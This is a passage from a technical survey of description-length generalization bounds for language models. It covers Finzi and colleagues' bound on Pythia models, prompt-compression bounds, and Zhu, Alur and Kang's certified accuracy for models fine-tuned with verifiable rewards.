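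average of (E[X_k | earlier tokens] − X_k) ≤ (Δ/s)·[c + average of (s·A_k − ln(1 + s·A_k))],

where c is the description length in nats plus ln(|K|/δ), divided by D. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The proof is closely related to that of the un-expected Bernstein lemma. With x = −A_k and η = s, the expression being averaged is −ln(1 − ηx) − ηx, which that lemma replaces with a multiple of x². Finzi and colleagues keep the logarithm, which makes their measure of variation about a fifth of its quadratic upper bound. The forecast Y_k serves as the reference. It is known once the earlier tokens are fixed, unlike a reference predictor's risk, so the bound needs no extra term for it.

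To apply the result to a language model, they round its weights to b bits and mix in some random guessing. If the model has N parameters and a vocabulary of V tokens, c is close to b·ln 2·N/D, and the gap is at most

c·ln V + Σ·√c + √(2c) + the increase in training loss from rounding.

Σ measures how far the token losses stray from their forecasts. The term √(2c) is the cost of mixing in random guesses.

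Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions with about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The variation Σ fell with the number of parameters N, approximately as 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which gives about 0.75 for 70 million parameters and 0.31 for 7 billion.

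The next table compares the terms, in nats per token, for two models with 7 billion parameters. The first has Pythia's ratio of tokens to parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000. The second has the size, rounding and dataset of LLaMA2-7B, assuming Σ is again 0.31. Neither total includes the loss from rounding.

| term | 20 tokens per parameter, 4 bits | 171 tokens per parameter, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
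| c | 0.139 | 0.008 |
| c·ln V | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| √(2c) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Σ·√c | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| total of the three terms | 2.14 | 0.24 |
| square-root term from Azuma's inequality, at least | 2.85 | 0.66 |

The variance-sensitive bound removes the large range ln V from the square-root term and leaves it only in a term proportional to c. At Pythia's ratio of tokens to parameters, c is so large that the gap falls by only about a quarter. With many more tokens per parameter, the gap falls by almost two thirds. In both cases the variance term is the smallest of the three, so a better estimate of the variance would barely tighten the bound.

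Training larger models on proportionally more data does not reduce c if the number of bits per parameter stays the same. Finzi and colleagues therefore also measure a model's description length by how much it learned during training. A receiver who starts with the same untrained model and makes the same update after decoding each token ends up with the trained model without being sent its weights. The information in the trained model is then at most about the sum, over all tokens, of the loss during training minus the loss of the final model.

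For the Pythia models, this measure grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. It was still larger than the size of the rounded weights, but the curves fitted to the two quantities cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters. Beyond that point, c would fall as models and datasets grow together, and √(2c) would eventually become the largest term. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better way of limiting the loss could remove this term.

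### Prompts and fine-tuned models

When a model is only adapted to a new task, the description needs to cover just the adaptation. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers the case where only the prompt changes. Under a uniform prior over prompts of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, describing a prompt takes 216 nats. With 200 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's form then allows a gap of 0.74, which is useless for most tasks. The paper looks for more informative priors. For example, if a prior gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 1/20, the description would shrink to 60 nats and the gap to 0.40.

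Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of language models fine-tuned using a program that checks their answers and rewards correct ones. They first train a large adaptation without regard to its size, then train a much smaller one to imitate it and round the smaller one's parameters to five levels. The bound remains valid because its complexity penalty depends only on the description of the final adaptation, however that adaptation was found.

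A language model's answers are random, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues treat the answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the model. With r sampled answers for each of m prompts, and a description of C bits, their bound is

expected accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r)·sqrt((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

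The tests on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts per area. The certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the compressed model and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. Small adaptations trained to imitate larger ones kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' accuracy. Training the small adaptations directly instead lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average.

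Zhu and colleagues call this a PAC-Bayes bound, but it is again a description-length bound, and its square-root term does not depend on the error rate. In three of the four areas, the complexity term loosened the bound by 7 to 8 percentage points. Because the reward is binary (right or wrong), the kl inequality could reduce this loosening wherever the model is accurate. At 90% accuracy, for instance, it would fall from 7.5 points to about 5, with no change to the model or its training.
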